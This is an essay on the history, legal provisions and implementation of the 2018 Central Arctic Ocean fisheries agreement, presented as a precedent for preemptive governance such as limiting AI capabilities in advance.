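# The 2018 Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement as a precedent for governing AI capabilities in advance

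## How ten governments came to regulate a fishery that did not exist, 2008 to 2018

The Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean is a treaty among Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. The ten parties signed it on 3 October 2018 at Ilulissat, Greenland, and it entered into force on 25 June 2021. It commits them for an initial sixteen years to keep their vessels from unregulated commercial fishing in about 2.8 million square kilometres of international water around the North Pole, and to study the ecosystem together.

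Nobody had ever fished the Central Arctic Ocean commercially. *The 2018 agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (Schatz, Proelss and Liu, 2019) describes the agreement as the first regional fisheries agreement to precede fishing in its area. The agreement is therefore an example of preemptive governance, in which governments adopt binding rules for an activity before anyone is able to carry it out. Proposals to limit AI capabilities before they become feasible follow the same approach.

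### Open access and retreating ice

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls fishing in an exclusive economic zone that reaches 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from its coast. The high seas lie beyond these zones. Vessels of any flag may in principle fish there, but states must cooperate to conserve high seas stocks and take account of the interests of neighbouring coastal states.

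*The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* (Calderwood and Ulmer, 2023), an interview-based history, starts by explaining that fish on the high seas are an open access resource. Each fleet has an incentive to catch as much as it can, because a competitor may take whatever it leaves, and the stock may collapse as a result. Fish also cross the 200-mile line, so even if a country manages a stock carefully on its own side, foreign boats can deplete it just outside.

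The usual remedy is a regional fisheries management organization, through which states set binding rules for fishing in a part of the sea. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 gave these organizations a central role in managing stocks that straddle the line between national waters and the high seas. It also required states to take a precautionary approach: "States shall be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate." Zahner's doctoral law thesis, *The 2018 Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries* (2023), describes the organizations as reactive, becoming involved only after years of excessive fishing had endangered a species. Meanwhile, high seas catches rose from under two million tonnes in the 1950s to over ten million in 2006.

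None of this mattered in practice in the central Arctic while ice kept fishing boats out. But the summer minimum of Arctic sea ice has shrunk by roughly 13% per decade since the 1970s, and many fish species are moving poleward as their old habitats warm. In May 2011 Alaska's two senators wrote to the US Secretary of State that much of the area north of the American and Russian zones was shallow enough to fish and already open for several months a year. So boats could reach part of the ocean well before anyone signed a treaty, but nobody had evidence of a stock worth fishing.

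### The pollock collapse in the Bering Sea

The Americans and Russians who worked on the Arctic had in mind the collapse of the pollock fishery in the central Bering Sea. When their two countries extended their fishing jurisdiction to 200 miles, they enclosed most of that sea but left a pocket of high seas in the middle, the "Donut Hole". As the two governments restricted foreign boats in their own zones, fleets from China, Japan, Poland and South Korea moved to the pocket to fish its large stock of pollock. Calderwood and Ulmer reproduce the reported catches, which rose from about 181,000 tonnes in 1984 to more than a million in 1986 and a peak of almost 1.45 million in 1989. The catch then fell to about 917,000 tonnes in 1990, 293,000 in 1991, 10,000 in 1992, under 2,000 in 1993 and nothing in 1994.

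This pocket covered less than 8% of the Bering Sea but supplied about 35% of its pollock catch in the years before the crash (Vylegzhanin, Young and Berkman, 2020, *The Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement*).

US fisheries managers predicted the boom and a possible bust, and called for a moratorium in 1988. Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska got the Senate to pass a resolution supporting it. The other fishing nations were not persuaded, because catches were excellent and international experts still thought the stock was large. The request also looked self-serving, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had closed its own pollock fishery. The United States did so only in 1992, when few fish were left. Six nations signed a convention to halt the fishing in 1994. The stock never recovered, and in 2007 scientists estimated it at 12% of its 1988 peak.

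Norway and Russia had a similar experience in the Barents Sea, where a change in temperature and salinity around 1990 drove cod into another pocket of high seas, the "Loophole". Foreign boats, especially Icelandic ones, began fishing there. Norwegian and Russian blacklists and boycotts had little effect, and the three countries settled only in 1999, after the catch had fallen steeply. The dispute was an awkward precedent for the Arctic because it showed how fast a fishery can appear when the water changes and how hard it is to get a country to leave once it has invested in fishing there.

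### From Alaska to the Oslo Declaration

By 2005 Stevens worried about a repeat further north. When a coalition of Alaskan conservationists, Native leaders and fishing interests approached him about closing Arctic waters, he advised them to start with US waters, so that foreign fleets would see the United States restrain itself first. He also introduced a joint resolution calling for an international treaty. Congress passed the resolution, and President George W. Bush signed it in June 2008.

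In its resolution, Congress called for one or more agreements to manage Arctic fish stocks that cross boundaries, and for one or more new international fisheries management organizations. Ten years later, the negotiators had agreed on an interim prohibition but had not created an organization.

In August 2009 the United States closed its own Arctic waters to commercial fishing until there was enough science to manage it. The fishing industry accepted the closure. Its leaders had found the idea contentious at first, but they had no commercial fishing in the area to give up.

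David Balton, the State Department official who led the American effort, had joined the Donut Hole talks as a young lawyer in 1991. In 2008 and 2009 he sounded out Russia and Canada on the proposal at regular fisheries meetings, but neither showed much interest. Russian managers did not believe that fish would move north in great numbers, or that a viable fishery would ever exist there. Zahner also counts Norway among the early doubters, and attributes the doubts of Russia and Norway to their having better data than the other countries, because the waters next to theirs were easier to reach.

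A symposium in Anchorage in 2009, with more than 200 participants, helped to narrow the area a treaty would cover. Until then the organisers had assumed that it would cover the whole Arctic Ocean. Norwegian scientists pointed out how many existing disputes that would involve, and Balton decided to pursue a treaty for only the high seas in the middle.

The five states whose zones surround that portion (Canada, Denmark for Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States) began formal talks in Oslo in June 2010. They agreed on little except that they needed more information, and they set up meetings of scientific experts alongside the talks. At a conference in Montreal in April 2012, two thousand scientists published an open letter calling for an international agreement. A month later the State Department, frustrated with the pace, circulated a draft. In September Vyacheslav Zilanov, who had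 led the Soviet side in the Donut Hole talks, told a Russian policy symposium that high seas enclaves needed rules in advance. Calderwood and Ulmer say the symposium played a critical part in changing Russia's approach.

Accounts differ on how much credit Russia deserves. Vylegzhanin, who teaches at Moscow's diplomatic university, and colleagues describe a bilateral initiative by Russia and the United States, and cite a joint statement of April 2013 against unregulated fishing in the central Arctic. Balton's *The Arctic Fisheries Agreement Enters into Force* (2021) presents Russia mainly as a doubter that later became the first party to ratify. The dates fit both accounts, since Russia held back for about four years and then helped.

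At Nuuk, Greenland, in February 2014, the five accepted that they could not yet get a binding treaty and settled for a declaration. They meant to sign it that year, but Russia's invasion of Crimea strained the talks, and they signed in Oslo on 16 July 2015, with little ceremony. In the Oslo Declaration, they agreed to let their vessels fish commercially in the area only under the rules of a regional fisheries management organization or a similar arrangement, and they promised a joint research programme. The declaration was not legally binding and covered only their own fleets. Vessels from other countries could still fish there without breaching it, so the five ended the text by inviting other interested states into a "broader process".

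### Five plus five

The five chose China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the EU as guests because they had a history of fishing far from home and a plausible interest in the Arctic. The United States initiated, hosted and chaired the first meeting, in December 2015, according to *The December 2015 Washington Meeting on High Seas Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean*, a commentary by the law-of-the-sea scholar Erik Molenaar for UiT, the Arctic University of Norway. Participants attended at American invitation. The chairman's statement, which ECO Magazine reprinted, called the meeting "exploratory in nature", although the Americans had submitted a draft agreement a month earlier.

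The delegations held six rounds of talks in two years, three in Washington and one each in Iqaluit, Tórshavn and Reykjavik. From October 2016 they had a chairman's text in the form of a binding treaty, and they hoped to finish at Tórshavn that autumn, but it took them another year. They concluded the negotiations in Washington on 30 November 2017, according to the chairman's statement for that round, *Meeting on High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2017).

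### What the parties disagreed about

Much of the friction came from the five coastal states' claim to a special role. They had asserted it as early as May 2008, when their ministers met at Ilulissat without the other members of the Arctic Council, the region's main intergovernmental forum, which had not dealt with fishing. The meeting excluded Finland, Iceland and Sweden, as well as the Indigenous organizations that have seats on the council. When the five ministers met again in 2010, the excluded governments protested, and Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, took their side. Iceland, which regards itself as an Arctic coastal state, kept objecting to the five-state format up to the Oslo Declaration.

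The legal basis for the claim was weak. Zahner concludes that the law of the sea obliges fishing states to consider coastal states' interests but gives coastal states no exclusive privilege on the high seas. Some of the other parties feared setting a precedent for coastal states to extend their control further out to sea. In the end, the coastal states got a sentence in the preamble recognising their "special responsibilities and special interests", a phrase the same five had used in their 1973 polar bear treaty. They did not get the proposed special voting rights or special say over the agreement's entry into force.

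A second quarrel was over what kind of instrument to adopt. The EU had suggested in 2008 that existing bodies could extend their mandates, such as the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), whose area overlaps part of the central Arctic. The coastal states preferred something new. According to Zahner, they would have risked losing their lead in the drafting in an established forum with a wide membership. They also disagreed among themselves about wording. The United States liked the word "moratorium", while Canada, Norway and Russia objected to both "moratorium" and "ban". China favoured a management organization for the area.

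The parties resolved this by agreeing to abstain from commercial fishing for now, do the research, and decide later whether to negotiate an organization that could open a fishery. This preserved the option for governments that wanted to fish eventually, and no one had to design catch rules before any fish had been found.

The parties then disagreed over who should lead the research. The EU proposed the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body based in Europe. China, Japan and South Korea, which wanted equal standing, strongly objected, as did the Alaskan seafood industry. After several meetings, the parties agreed to run a Joint Program of Scientific Research and Monitoring themselves.

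According to Balton, the coastal states wanted to hold off a fishery for longer, while the others, particularly the Asian states and the EU, wanted a shorter term. They compromised on sixteen years, with successive five-year extensions unless any party objects.

The parties still had to settle who would decide when fishing could start. A decision of that importance requires the consensus of all the parties, according to a summary by the conservation organization WWF, so Iceland can block an opening as easily as Russia can. The parties resolved their last disagreements with a package covering decision-making, entry into force, duration and the coastal states' special status. A delegation that gave way on one issue could therefore gain on another, so I don't treat each term as a separate victory.

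### What each side gained

Balton says the ten agreed because they did not know enough about the ecosystem to manage a fishery there, and because preventing unregulated fishing was in their mutual interest. He stresses that they held to this through Russia's annexation of Crimea, the dispute over Russian interference in the 2016 US election and worsening relations between the United States and China. Balton is describing his own success, and the best-known history, by Calderwood and Ulmer, is not fully independent of his account. They relied on anonymous interviews, and they thank Balton and several of the campaigners for help in piecing the story together. Zahner, who worked mainly from documents and the legal literature, is a better check.

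Zahner confirms the positions that Balton describes but puts more emphasis on the coastal states' self-interest. These states can catch Arctic fish both in their own zones and on the high seas. Fish moving north must first pass through those zones, where the coastal states can catch them without sharing. Closing the high seas therefore protects their domestic stocks, and they give up comparatively little by doing so. By moving first, they also got to choose who else would join the negotiations, which Zahner calls a "nice side effect".

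The other five can reach a Central Arctic fishery only through the high seas, and they gave up more of what they might have wanted in return for status. China, Japan and South Korea, which are non-voting observers at the Arctic Council, are full parties to the agreement, and Calderwood and Ulmer describe them as eager for that standing. Iceland got the equal seat that the coastal states had denied it. The EU secured a say in any future fishery, and in 2013 its consumers were already eating about half of the fish caught in polar seas. Molenaar similarly judges in *The CAOF Agreement. Key Issues of International Fisheries Law* that the two groups had fundamentally different fisheries interests, and that broader concerns about the law of the sea and the Arctic also drove the final deal.

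Agreement was much easier to reach because no one was fishing. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Q&A* on the accord, the interviewee attributed its good prospects to the absence of any "countervailing pressure to initiate commercial fisheries right away". Calderwood and Ulmer draw the same lesson from the Donut Hole and the Loophole. Still, the governments must have seen some value in a future Arctic fishery, because they bargained over how many years to forgo it.

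Pew had an opinion on the result and also contributed to it by paying for a series of expert meetings in China, South Korea and Japan. The first meeting, in January 2015, recommended bringing those three countries into the talks.

Inuit organizations had to press for a role in decisions about Arctic fishing. Few people on the Arctic coast fish the high seas, but heavy fishing there could deplete the stocks on which coastal communities depend. During the American closure, Native communities had complained that fisheries managers were not consulting them, and Caleb Pungowiyi, a former president of the Inuit Circumpolar Conference (now Council), coordinated their part in the discussions. Inuit leaders were left out of the 2008 Ilulissat meeting and responded in 2009 with a declaration demanding a role as active partners in Arctic decisions. In 2014 the Inuit Circumpolar Council called on states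 to include Inuit in every body dealing with Arctic fishing.

Canada, Denmark and the United States included Indigenous representatives in their delegations. James Stotts, who headed the council's Alaskan branch, was on the American delegation and argued for including Indigenous perspectives in the text. The parties agreed that their research must take account of Indigenous and local knowledge. The passage that Calderwood and Ulmer quote allows the parties to form committees in which representatives of Arctic communities "may participate". Balton describes the agreement more strongly, saying that it "guarantees" Indigenous participation in carrying it out.

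## What the agreement forbids, permits and leaves open

Article 3 of the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* (Fisheries and Oceans Canada) allows a party to let its vessels fish commercially in the Agreement Area only under the measures of a regional fisheries management organization or similar arrangement, or under interim measures that the ten parties adopt together. No organization had authorised fishing there by 2024, as Sakati notes in *Promoting Strong Arctic Governance and Ensuring an Aspirational Marine Resources Treaty's Effectiveness*, so the parties' vessels could not fish there commercially. Commentators often call the agreement a moratorium, though that word had divided the negotiators and appears nowhere in its fifteen articles.

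Article 1 defines fishing to include searching for fish, so a company that sends a trawler to look for a commercial stock is already fishing under the agreement. A party may authorise exploratory fishing, which tests whether a commercial fishery would be feasible and sustainable, only under measures that the parties were to adopt jointly within three years of entry into force. They missed that deadline, but the delay did not open the area to exploratory fishing, because no party may authorise it without the measures. The measures must limit the duration, scope and scale of such fishing. A party planning it must notify the others and let them comment, but does not need their consent to each plan.

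Scientists may catch fish for research without joint approval, provided they do not undermine the other restrictions. Dodds (2019), in *'Real interest'?*, expected that it would be difficult to distinguish research from exploratory fishing. Both involve catching fish to produce data, and they differ in what the data are for.

### A boundary that can move

The agreement gives no coordinates for the Agreement Area, which Article 1 describes as the single stretch of high seas surrounded by waters in which the five coastal states exercise fisheries jurisdiction. The area's edge therefore moves whenever one of the five lawfully moves the limit of its jurisdiction. Norway moved its limit in 2001, according to Vylegzhanin and colleagues, by redrawing the Svalbard baselines from which it measures its 200-mile zone. The United States could do the same off Alaska.

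The agreement also leaves out sedentary seabed species, which belong to the coastal state whose continental shelf they live on. A shelf claim covers the seabed and its resources, and Vylegzhanin and colleagues are clear that the water above remains high seas even if most of the seabed ends up under national jurisdiction. Sakati therefore seems mistaken in worrying that the coastal states' overlapping shelf claims, including a Russian one to nearly 70% of the area, could shrink the high seas substantially.

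### Why NEAFC matters

Under Article 3, parties can authorise fishing under the rules of organizations that "have been or may be established", so an existing body can qualify. NEAFC already has the power to regulate fishing in a part of the Agreement Area that Sakati places north of Greenland. If NEAFC adopted suitable measures for a fishery there, a party could authorise vessels under them without asking the other nine. This reading is supported by Article 14, under which the agreement shall not undermine the mandate of any existing fisheries body. On the wording, the parties' consensus rule does not protect NEAFC's part of the area in the same way as the rest.

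To qualify, the organization must operate in accordance with international law and manage fishing by "recognized international standards". Zahner takes these standards to include the precautionary approach and attention to the whole ecosystem, but thinks the organization only needs to be able to manage fishing this way, even if it does not yet do so.

Zahner also considers the Joint Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Commission, through which the two countries set catch limits for the stocks they share, mostly cod, haddock and capelin, wherever those stocks range. The parties to the 2018 agreement disagreed about the commission's legal status and reach, and left both questions out of the text. They might have to return to those questions if Barents Sea cod followed the retreating ice into the Agreement Area.

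### What the parties must find out first

Article 4 gave the parties two years to set up the Joint Program, adopt a protocol for sharing data and settle the procedures for joint scientific meetings. *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2022), the official version in the Canada Treaty Series, gives the date of entry into force as 25 June 2021, so all three were due by 25 June 2023. The exploratory fishing rules were due a year later.

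The purpose of the research is to determine whether the area has, or might one day have, stocks that fleets could fish sustainably, and how fishing them would affect the ecosystem. The scientists must meet at least every two years, and at least two months before the governments do, so that the governments have their advice in time.

Article 5 contains the reopening condition. The parties meet at least every two years and must consider whether the "distribution, migration and abundance" of fish would support a sustainable commercial fishery, taking account of the precautionary approach and possible harm to the ecosystem. The article sets no minimum stock size or required level of scientific confidence. A favourable finding does not itself open the fishery, because the parties must still decide how to respond. *The Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement* (Molenaar, 2025) describes the treaty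 as setting the conditions for fishing to begin, though most of those conditions are procedural.

### A stock appears in 2030

Suppose that surveys in 2030 suggest a harvestable stock, and that it lies outside NEAFC's part of the area. The quickest route to a commercial catch has five steps:

1. Scientists present the results at a joint meeting, at least two months before the parties meet.
2. The parties consider whether the stock would support a sustainable fishery, and decide to start negotiating a new fisheries organization or arrangement.
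3. Once those talks have begun, the parties agree on mechanisms to keep the stock sustainable.
4. They adopt interim measures that allow fishing for that stock.
5. A party authorises its own vessel to fish under those measures.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 are decisions of substance, which Article 6 requires the parties to make by consensus, meaning that no party formally objects at the time of the decision. A government that stays silent therefore does not block a decision. If Japan formally objects at step 2, the talks do not start, and the parties cannot skip ahead to interim measures, because Article 5 allows these only once talks are under way. The other nine cannot call the question procedural and settle it by majority vote, because a question counts as one of substance if any party considers it so. The agreement does not require Japan to give a scientific reason. The area stays closed, and the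 others can try again at the next meeting, perhaps in 2032. An objection at step 3 or 4 would have the same effect.

Japan's opponents would probably get little help from the dispute procedures. Article 7 borrows these from the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement and applies them even to parties that never joined that treaty. But they cover only disputes about how to interpret or apply the 2018 agreement, and a government that objects is using its right under Article 6.

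Instead of steps 3 and 4, the parties could wait for the new organization to form and set its own catch rules, but this would be slow. Zahner points out that the present agreement took over a decade to go from the first concrete proposals to implementation, and a new organization would also have to divide a catch among its members. If talks of that length began in 2030, they would run past the end of the agreement's first term.

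A government determined to fish could instead withdraw, which Article 12 allows at any time on at least six months' written notice. The agreement would still bind the other nine parties, but the departing state's vessels could fish under the general law of the sea. A single objection therefore keeps the area closed only to the fleets of governments that remain in the agreement.

### A party objects in 2036

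The agreement's initial sixteen-year term ends in June 2037. It then renews for successive five-year periods unless a party formally objects. Under Article 13, a party can send its objection to Canada, the depositary, at least six months before the term expires, or by about 25 December 2036 for the initial term. It can also object at the last meeting of the parties before expiry, so a government that missed the December deadline could still object at a meeting in spring 2037, if that were the last one.

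An objection from any one party would end the agreement for all ten in June 2037. The other nine could not vote to keep it in force, although they could negotiate a new one among themselves.

Any single government can therefore keep the fishery closed until the first term ends in 2037, because fishing can start only if no party objects. A government that wants to fish can also end the closure at that point by objecting to renewal. It could use this power as leverage well before the deadline, for example by offering not to object in 2036 if the others agree to start talks in 2030.

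Each signatory could also block the agreement at the outset, because Article 11 required all ten to ratify it or consent in an equivalent form before it entered into force. Eight had done so by April 2020, according to Vylegzhanin and colleagues, but the agreement could not take effect until China, the last signatory, did so in 2021.

If the agreement expired, the parties' duties under the law of the sea would continue, as they recognise in Article 14, and NEAFC would keep its powers in its own part of the area. Elsewhere, the specific restriction on commercial fishing would end. Article 13 calls for an effective transition to any successor agreement, but that helps only if the parties have negotiated one.

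By then they would also know much more about the fish. Sakati argues that the shared research could speed up a collapse, because every fleet would know where to go as soon as the restriction ended. This would happen only if the research succeeded and the negotiations failed, which is realistic when one party can stop the negotiations. Governments that foresee this might withhold their best data, but that would not help much, because the parties could hardly set sensible catch limits without it.

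### Enforcement and outsiders

Article 3 requires the parties to "ensure compliance". In practice this leaves enforcement to flag states, each of which polices the ships on its own register. The agreement has no scheme for boarding and inspecting vessels at sea, no common tracking system and no penalties. Sarris (2024), in *International law and governance of the arctic in an era of climate change*, argues that fisheries rules need tools for monitoring and surveillance to be effective. Sakati adds that the parties would struggle to catch violators in such a large and remote area.

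There has been no fishing to inspect so far. Sarris concedes that analysing enforcement in the central Arctic is for now "a sheer academic exercise", though it will matter once the first fishing vessels can get there. The parties could add an inspection scheme when they adopt fishing rules, but they would need consensus, and a government whose fleet was already breaking the rules would have a reason to object.

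The agreement does not bind non-parties. Bromund (2019), in *Commercial Fishing in the High Seas Arctic*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned that they could undermine it. Sakati, citing Bromund (2021), in *The Central Arctic Ocean Fishing Agreement*, names Peru, Indonesia, Chile and the Philippines as countries whose fleets might do so. Owners could also register their boats in countries such as Panama and the Bahamas, which many foreign-owned fishing vessels use as flags of convenience. Under Article 8, the parties must encourage non-parties to act consistently with the agreement and must take lawful measures to deter vessels that undermine it.

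Geography gives the parties more leverage than Article 8 suggests. Vylegzhanin and colleagues maintain that no foreign vessel can work safely in the central Arctic without support from at least one coastal state, which controls the nearby ports, communications and rescue services. According to Sakati, any port outside the parties' control is well over a thousand miles from the edge of the Arctic Ocean. Sakati proposes that the parties deny port services to offenders, as South Pacific governments agreed to do in 1989 against boats using driftnets. This looks like the most practical answer to both complaints, since it would work against the parties' own vessels as well as outsiders and would not require patrols in the central Arctic.

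Another remedy would be to admit more countries. Under Article 10, the parties may invite states with a "real interest" to join. Dodds asks how a government could show such an interest in a fishery that does not exist, and suggests that research might become a way to stake a claim. Wider membership would also give more governments a veto. Sakati would deal with this by letting three-quarters of the members approve conservation rules, as the International Whaling Commission does.

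That proposal treats the veto mainly as an obstacle to conservation, which it often is in bodies that manage active fisheries. But the central Arctic fishery starts out closed, and during the first term any party can veto opening it. If a three-quarters rule also applied to opening the fishery, eight of the ten parties could open it, and keeping it closed would take three objectors instead of one. The rule would be more useful at renewal, when it could stop a single government from ending the agreement.

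Sakati's broader complaint is that the parties postponed the hardest part, designing a permanent system. A fair one would be easier to design now, while they do not know which of them would gain from a fishery, than after a valuable stock has turned up. The parties took the opposite view in the preamble, calling a new organization "premature" because commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable soon. Zahner gives their caution some support, since such an organization would require time, money and staff, and nobody knows whether it will have anything to manage. But the case for waiting weakens as 2037 approaches, because a negotiation started after a discovery may not finish in time.

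### Only fish, and only in the water

The agreement does not cover shipping, seabed mining or military activity in the same ocean. *Reconsidering the role of international law in the Arctic* (2026) proposes a moratorium on extractive activities that would build on the agreement. Other rules already cover some of these activities, such as the International Maritime Organization's Polar Code, which applies to ships there. Minerals would be much harder to include than fish, because the coastal states expect to hold sovereign rights over most of the seabed and would have to give up resources they regard as their own.

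Dodds, a political geographer, argues that this narrow scope reflects more than a gap in the law, and that the governments helped to create the "Central Arctic Ocean" they then set out to manage. Scientists working from drifting ice stations in the late 1950s already wrote of a central Arctic Ocean, with a small "c", when they described currents and submarine ridges. A member of one national delegation told Dodds that the term entered formal talks on living resources only in 2011. Negotiators wanted a more precise term than "Arctic Ocean" because the coastal states did not want the discussion to spread to the Barents Sea or the Bering Strait.

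The limits of the agreement area follow national fishing zones rather than the boundaries of any ecosystem, and water, heat, ice and fish move across them. Dodds argues that by naming the area and treating it chiefly as a fishery, governments also shape who has a recognised stake in it. During the negotiations, the five coastal states established themselves as "central Arctic Ocean coastal States". Indigenous peoples and navies have interests there that extend well beyond commercial fish.

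The moving boundary supports Dodds's argument, since Norway could alter the area by redrawing lines on Svalbard. However, Article 3 accounts for fish that cross the boundary by requiring the parties to make their measures on either side compatible. The area's legal status also predates the agreement, as these waters were high seas long before 2018. The governments added a closed list of ten parties with the right to decide together when their fleets may start fishing there.

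## The agreement in operation, 2021 to 2026

In the agreement's first five years, the ten parties met regularly and planned a research programme, and no commercial boat fished in the Agreement Area. But they failed to agree on the rules for exploratory fishing, which the treaty required by June 2024, and in 2025 their scientists were still working out common survey methods.

The governments make decisions at the Conference of the Parties, which first met in November 2022. Bloom (2022), in *Significance and Implications of the Agreement*, told a symposium in Incheon, South Korea, that this was an important moment for Arctic cooperation. A Scientific Coordinating Group, with members from all ten parties, advises the conference and runs the Joint Program.

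### Planning the research

The scientific group adopted the Joint Program in April 2024, according to *The Central Arctic Ocean Offers a Chance to Do Things Differently* (Fuller, 2024), written for the conservation group Oceans North. In Incheon that June, the governments adopted a plan for carrying it out (Inuit Circumpolar Council, *Indigenous Knowledge Strongly Asserted at the Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement*, 2024). They also have a protocol for sharing data.

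Much less had happened in practice by the following spring, judging by the parties' record of their meetings, CAOFA's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025). The working group for mapping and monitoring told the other scientists in March 2025 that it had done very little in the past year. It was supposed to produce four documents on standard methods, so that scientists could compare, say, one country's trawl hauls with another's. Governments had nominated people to write them, but only one writing team had found a leader, none of the teams had met, and nobody had finished a document. The working group had also gone more than a year without a second co-chair. It decided to concentrate on the two most urgent documents, on trawling for fish and detecting them with sonar, and to finish both by July 2025.

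Data sharing also moved slowly. Some parties did not reply when the co-chairs of the data working group asked them for participants. The scientists communicated mostly by e-mail because they had trouble finding an online platform that gave all ten parties equal access. Some governments already had data they could contribute to a common database, but the group wanted a formal data management plan first. In November 2024, the group warned that without staff, computers and software it could only write standards and leave data holders to apply them.

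John Bengtson, the American scientist who then chaired the group, raised the problem with the governments at their conference in Tromsø, Norway, in June 2025. He told them that the success of the Joint Program depended heavily on what they provided, and asked for ships, people and the involvement of their national Arctic programmes. He did not say how large any shortfall was. Vernae Angnaboogok, an adviser to the Inuit Circumpolar Council's Alaskan branch, had been blunter the previous November, saying that the scientific group had limited funding and capacity and that the Inuit organization had the same problem.

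The governments responded by encouraging one another to contribute. They also praised the "very extensive progress" made so far, which is hard to reconcile with the working group's own account. They may have meant the national expeditions, which the scientists reported were already collecting useful data. Joint work under the Joint Program had barely begun, and the scheduling of ships for joint expeditions was still to be discussed.

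The scientific group met again in Hangzhou in March 2026, the first time China had hosted it, according to GMT8 Press' *Our country first hosted the scientific coordination mechanism meeting* (2026).

Inuit representatives still attend as members of national delegations. In March 2025 they presented joint research by Inuit and scientists on bowhead and beluga whales, ringed seals, Arctic char and ocean currents, and the scientific group thought some of these projects could serve as templates. Although Inuit had taken part in the negotiations years earlier, the group had not yet settled how researchers should request Indigenous knowledge, who would own it once it was in the database, or how to use it in an analysis. The data working group planned to make recommendations by autumn 2025.

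### The rules for exploratory fishing

At the Incheon conference in June 2024, the parties missed their deadline for the exploratory fishing rules and gave themselves another year. Oceans North's *Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement Meeting Ends with Step Forward for Conservation* (2024) still presented the meeting as significant progress. WWF, which had argued going into the meeting that late rules would be better than weak ones, welcomed the delay.

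All ten parties sent delegations to the June 2025 meeting in Tromsø, which 84 people attended, 17 of them online. So much of the wording of the draft rules was still unsettled that Adam Burns, the Canadian chairing the negotiations, suggested discussing the underlying policy questions first. The delegates made some progress, but Burns had no text to put to the conference. The parties agreed to try to adopt one by their next meeting.

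The parties' main disagreement is over who approves a fishing plan. The treaty requires only notice and a chance to comment, but the Tromsø draft left open whether a party would submit its plan to the conference for "information", "comment" or "approval" after the scientific group had reviewed it. Under either of the first two options, the party would still make the final decision about its own vessel. If the conference had to approve the plan, any party could probably stop another's exploratory fishing by objecting. That would considerably extend the veto each party already has over commercial fishing.

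The parties also disagree about how much they must know before anyone fishes. One disputed clause would rule out exploratory fishing until research surveys had covered the proposed area and established what lives there. Another would require the conference first to define vulnerable ecosystems and decide how vessels should avoid them. But exploratory fishing is meant to supply missing data, as the Russian scientist Alexander Glubokov stressed to the scientific group in 2024. Under the strictest version of the draft, the parties would have to collect much of this data by other means before exploratory fishing could begin. Collecting it could take many years at the Joint Program's pace so far.

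WWF's *Staying the course on precaution*, written after the Tromsø meeting, raises the concern that exploratory fishing could become a backdoor to commercial fishing. To prevent this, the draft would bar exploratory fishing for profit, limit each plan to two years and have the conference cap catches and fishing effort.

Fisheries managers normally use the term "vulnerable marine ecosystem" for seabed features that fishing gear can easily damage. The scientific group recommended starting with cold-water corals, sponges, hydrothermal vents and seamounts. Some delegates in Tromsø also wanted to include sea ice. China objected that no fisheries organization had classified sea-ice habitats, spawning grounds or migration routes this way, and said the parties should follow existing practice. Indigenous delegates replied that marine mammals breathe, breed and give birth around the ice, and that its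 edge supports much of the food web. Following existing practice would give the parties a definition that other organizations have already tested, but those organizations manage seas with little or no ice, so their practice doesn't settle what needs protection in the central Arctic.

The draft's inspection rules require satellite tracking and daily catch reports to the vessel's own government. The delegates had not agreed whether that government should pass the catch data to the scientific group every 14 days or every 30, or whether the observer on board could come from the vessel's own country. One disputed clause would let inspectors from one party board another's vessels under the rules of the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement until the parties adopted their own. Another would create a committee to review compliance. Accepting these clauses would fill part of the treaty's enforcement gap, at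 least for exploratory vessels.

The parties also have to coordinate with NEAFC in the part of the area where their mandates overlap. The draft includes a disputed ban on exploratory fishing there until the two bodies have an arrangement for working together. The conference asked its chair, Nadia Bouffard of Canada, to negotiate the arrangement with NEAFC's president.

The negotiators met in Tokyo from 3 to 5 February 2026. The Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026), which took part, pushed for stronger rules on what a vessel must do when it meets sea ice, and reported that the parties had not agreed on the measures as a whole. The next conference was in Brussels from 16 to 18 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting* (2026). *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean*, written by four WWF staff members on the eve of that conference, stated that the parties had yet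 to agree on the conditions for exploratory fishing.

The parties evidently left Brussels without an agreement too. A month later, in a recorded talk to a UN workshop, Bouffard described the rules as still under negotiation (transcribed in United Nations, *Opportunities and challenges in further addressing the impacts of bottom fisheries*, 2026). The parties had accepted that they needed a protocol for protecting sea ice and asked the scientists for advice on it. They had still not settled the questions about boarding, observers and NEAFC, or whether vessels could transfer catch to other ships at sea. Bouffard ended with the question of whether the conference or the flag state would approve exploratory fishing.

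The conference has put off its next meeting until 2028, the latest year the treaty permits after a meeting in 2026, to allow time for this work. If the parties wait until then to adopt the rules, they will be at least three and a half years late.

The delay does the parties little harm at present. The area stays closed to exploratory fishing until they agree, and in 2024 WWF saw no imminent interest in fishing there. The closure also gives an advantage to governments that want strict rules, because they can hold out indefinitely and no party can send a vessel until all of them are satisfied. This may help explain why the parties have been so slow, though they have also been slow on less contentious matters. The United Kingdom expressed interest in joining in 2024, and a year later the parties were still discussing how a country should apply and what would count as a "real interest" in the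 area.

### Meetings with Russia

The agreement had been in force for eight months when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia was then chairing the Arctic Council, and the other seven members stopped attending the council's meetings. Official meetings were still on hold when Norway took over the chair in May 2023. The working groups resumed work by written procedure that August and began holding virtual meetings in February 2024, according to Marine Link.

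The fisheries conference, by contrast, met every year from 2022 to 2026, with Russian experts present each time (Balton, 2026, *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*). Russian scientists also took part in the scientific group's online meeting in November 2024. When the EU offered to host the 2026 conference, it confirmed that it would help participants with entry requirements and do its best to let all parties attend on equal terms, presumably with the Russians in mind.

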